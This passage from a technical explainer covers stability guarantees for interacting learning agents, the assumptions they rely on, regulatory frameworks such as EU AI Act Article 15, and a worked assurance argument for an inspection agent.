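For agents with two actions each, the proof goes as follows. Let gₖ be agent k's incentive to raise the probability xₖ of its first action, so that its gain is (xₖ − pₖ)gₖ(x). Slowing some agents to a standstill shows that the part of J that belongs to the remaining agents must also have purely imaginary eigenvalues. Nonzero ones come in pairs, iλ and −iλ, whose product λ² is positive, so the determinant of every such part of −J is zero or positive. By a theorem that Moré and Rheinboldt proved in 1973, any two joint strategies x and y then have at least one agent k for which

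(xₖ − yₖ) [gₖ(x) − gₖ(y)] ≤ 0.

If y is the equilibrium p, then gₖ(y) is zero and the left side is agent k's gain. So for any nearby joint strategy the agents try, at least one agent gains nothing.

Uniform stability alone does not bring agents back after a push, but adding a little smoothing does. So and Ma study agents that move a fraction η towards a smoothed best reply in each round. With an entropic penalty, this reply is the Boltzmann rule with β in place of T. Near a locally uniformly stable equilibrium, the agents converge to the smoothed equilibrium for every β if η is small enough. Lowering β brings the smoothed equilibrium closer to the Nash equilibrium, but the permitted η shrinks with β², so halving the remaining error takes about four times as many rounds. If a mixed equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some choice of penalties makes learning unstable for every η once β is small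 enough.

The theorem does not cover strict equilibria because their stability does not depend on J. An agent that deviates alone from a strict equilibrium immediately loses payoff, which brings the agents back after a small push. At a mixed equilibrium, each agent is indifferent between its actions, so what happens after a deviation depends on J.

So and Ma's test of Pareto optimality would not reveal the problem with mutual defection either. If the agents cooperate with probabilities c₁ and c₂, the first agent's gain is −c₁(2 − c₂), which is never positive, so mutual defection is strategically Pareto optimal. The test removes the part of the payoffs that contains the damage each defector does to the other.

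The test can miss the same kind of damage at a mixed equilibrium. Suppose each agent in Matching Pennies also loses 10 whenever the other plays heads. Playing heads and tails with equal probability is still the equilibrium and still uniformly stable, but each agent earns −5 on average. If both always played tails, they would earn 1 and −1. According to So and Ma, their result rules out Prisoner's Dilemma behaviour "up to strategic equivalence", and this example shows how much that qualification matters.

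Uniform stability can also be fragile. With three agents that have two actions each, J has three eigenvalues. Nonzero imaginary eigenvalues come in pairs, so one of the three has to be zero. This requires an exact equality between payoffs, which almost any payoff error breaks.

### What a guarantee assumes

Even if people want the equilibrium, a stability guarantee covers only a particular game, learning rule, disturbance limit, set of agents and starting region, any of which can change after deployment.

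The game changes whenever its payoffs change, for instance because demand shifts or an operator rewrites an agent's goal. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, telling one of two patient sellers to plan less far ahead cut the price increase from 22 to 10 per cent. An operator can compare recorded payoffs with those in the model, but agents produce little data about actions they rarely take. If an action's payoff has a standard deviation of 1, estimating its average to within 0.1 takes about 400 observations, or about 40,000 rounds if the agent chooses that action 1 per cent of the time.

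A software update can replace the learning rule, and for language-model agents nobody can write the rule down. Operators can record versions and settings, and test how an agent responds to known payoffs. With T = 1, a Boltzmann learner should choose an action whose payoff is 1 higher than the alternative's about 73 per cent of the time. If it does so in 80 per cent of 1,000 trials, its real exploration rate is closer to 0.72. The box that kept both agents in Matching Pennies between 20 and 80 per cent required T above 0.87, so that guarantee would no longer hold.

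Disturbances can exceed their limit because an attacker chooses them, or because many agents make the same error at once. If 100 agents have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, their average error has a standard deviation of 0.001, but this rises to 0.01 if they all make the same error because they rely on the same faulty model or data feed. Operators can estimate each agent's disturbance by subtracting the change the learning equations predict from the observed change, then check whether these estimates are correlated between agents.

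People may have little time to intervene when a multi-agent system goes wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms made the crash worse but did not cause it.

New agents can invalidate a guarantee even if they behave well. In the earlier ring of 20 agents with an influence bound of 1, the convergence theorem requires an exploration rate above 2. If a new agent interacts with all 20, each existing agent has three neighbours and needs a rate above 3, while the new agent needs a rate above 20. A register of active agents would show the new agent, but the operator also needs to know which agents affect each other.

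Finally, a restart, a corrupted memory or a large disturbance can place agents outside the region from which they return to their original behaviour. In the Stag Hunt, that region ends where agents hunt stag 43 per cent of the time. It takes about 200 recorded choices to distinguish a rate of 50 per cent from one of 43 per cent, so an alarm has to go off well before the agents reach the boundary.

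### What public frameworks require

International guidance on AI agents from July 2026 includes multi-agent stability among its principles. It uses the term to mean resilience to failures that arise from interactions between agents, such as coordination failures, feedback loops and errors that spread. Under the guidance, developers should set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information, and work out how errors could accumulate. Deployers should test agents together, even if each has passed its own safety evaluation.

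This is broader and less exact than stability in control theory. The principle does not refer to an equilibrium, a rate of return or a maximum disturbance. Some of the measures it describes, such as limits on the number of agents and on the damage a failure can do, do not depend on any of these and can work even if nobody knows how the agents learn.

Hammond and colleagues use concepts closer to stability theory. They treat a multi-agent system as a set of equations for how its variables change. If the agents are fixed, the variables are their actions and the state of the environment. If the agents adapt, their strategies are variables too. The chapter on destabilising dynamics covers feedback loops, cycles, chaos, abrupt shifts after small changes, and agents facing behaviour they did not encounter in training. For example, it cites work on automated bidders in auctions whose rules make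 honest bidding the best strategy. The bidders' learning can fail to settle, and the auction then loses this property.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require monitoring in safety-critical areas, with agents having to pause or return to earlier strategies if their behaviour crosses a threshold. For the most important systems, regulators might also limit the size and frequency of learning updates or the number of interacting agents. These proposals are not binding. A pause also would not correct a harmful equilibrium, because algorithms like those Calvano and colleagues studied would return to charging high prices afterwards.

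Article 15 of the European Union's binding AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may meet this requirement with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn after release, its developer must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any such feedback loops.

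These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The list includes safety components in road traffic and electricity supply, but not ordinary retail pricing, so Article 15 would usually not apply to the pricing algorithms in the collusion experiments. Even if it did, it is unclear whether high prices that reinforce each other would count as biased outputs.

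Neither Article 15 nor the guidance on multi-agent stability requires a stability proof, and Hammond and colleagues don't propose requiring one. Developers couldn't produce a proof for most deployed agents, because the theorems require the exact learning rule and payoffs. If a system is simple enough, they could still use a proof as evidence of resilience.

### A worked assurance argument

An assurance argument connects a claim about a system to its assumptions and evidence, and sets out what happens if an assumption fails. Suppose an agent decides every hour which of two sites to inspect. A haulier's agent learns which site to use and earns more if it avoids inspection. The inspection agent is a Q-learner with T = 1.6 that earns 1 if it picks the haulier's site and −1 otherwise. Errors change its recorded rewards by at most 0.1. The regulator requires each site to always have at least a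 20 per cent chance of inspection.

The claim is that the agent meets this requirement, whatever the haulier does. Each of the agent's two scores is a weighted average of its starting value and past rewards. If all of these lie between −1.1 and 1.1, the scores never differ by more than 2.2. By the Boltzmann rule, the probability of choosing either site is then at most

1/(1 + exp(−2.2/1.6)) = 79.8 per cent,

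which leaves at least 20.2 per cent for the other. This holds at any learning rate, and the agents need not converge.

The drawback of the guarantee is that, if the haulier always used the same site, the agent would still carry out about 22 per cent of its inspections at the other one. The regulator has to decide whether that is worthwhile and whether 20 per cent is enough.

| Assumption | Evidence | Sign of failure | Action |
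|---|---|---|---|
| Game: true rewards lie between −1 and 1 | Review of the reward code | The code or the stakes change | Use the backup schedule and recalculate T |
| Learning rule: Boltzmann rule with T of at least 1.6 | Tests with known payoffs | A new version, or test results that don't fit T | Restore the approved version |
| Disturbance limit: reward errors of at most 0.1 | Sensor tests | A recorded reward outside −1.1 to 1.1 | Discard the reward, use the backup schedule and repair the sensor |
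| Set of agents: one haulier | List of authorised agents | A second haulier appears | Use the backup schedule and recalculate T |
| Starting region: both scores lie between −1.1 and 1.1 | Automatic check at every start | A score outside the range | Reset both scores to zero |

The backup schedule chooses between the two sites by coin toss. This meets the requirement without any assumption about payoffs or learning. Pausing would be wrong here, because nobody would inspect either site.

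The haulier row shows why the action has to be taken quickly. If the agent's reward is the sum of its results against two hauliers, the reward can range from −2 to 2, or slightly further with errors. One site could then receive 93 per cent of inspections at an exploration rate of T = 1.6. The rate would have to rise to about 3.03 to meet the requirement again.

The operator should also monitor the inspections, in case an assumption fails unnoticed. If the claim is true, the chance that a given site receives fewer than 9 of 100 inspections is below 0.1 per cent, so such a result should trigger the backup schedule. If a site's chance of inspection had fallen to 7 per cent, this check would detect the fall within 100 inspections about 73 per cent of the time. It would detect a fall to 15 per cent only about 3 per cent of the time, so the operator would need a longer record to notice smaller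 violations.
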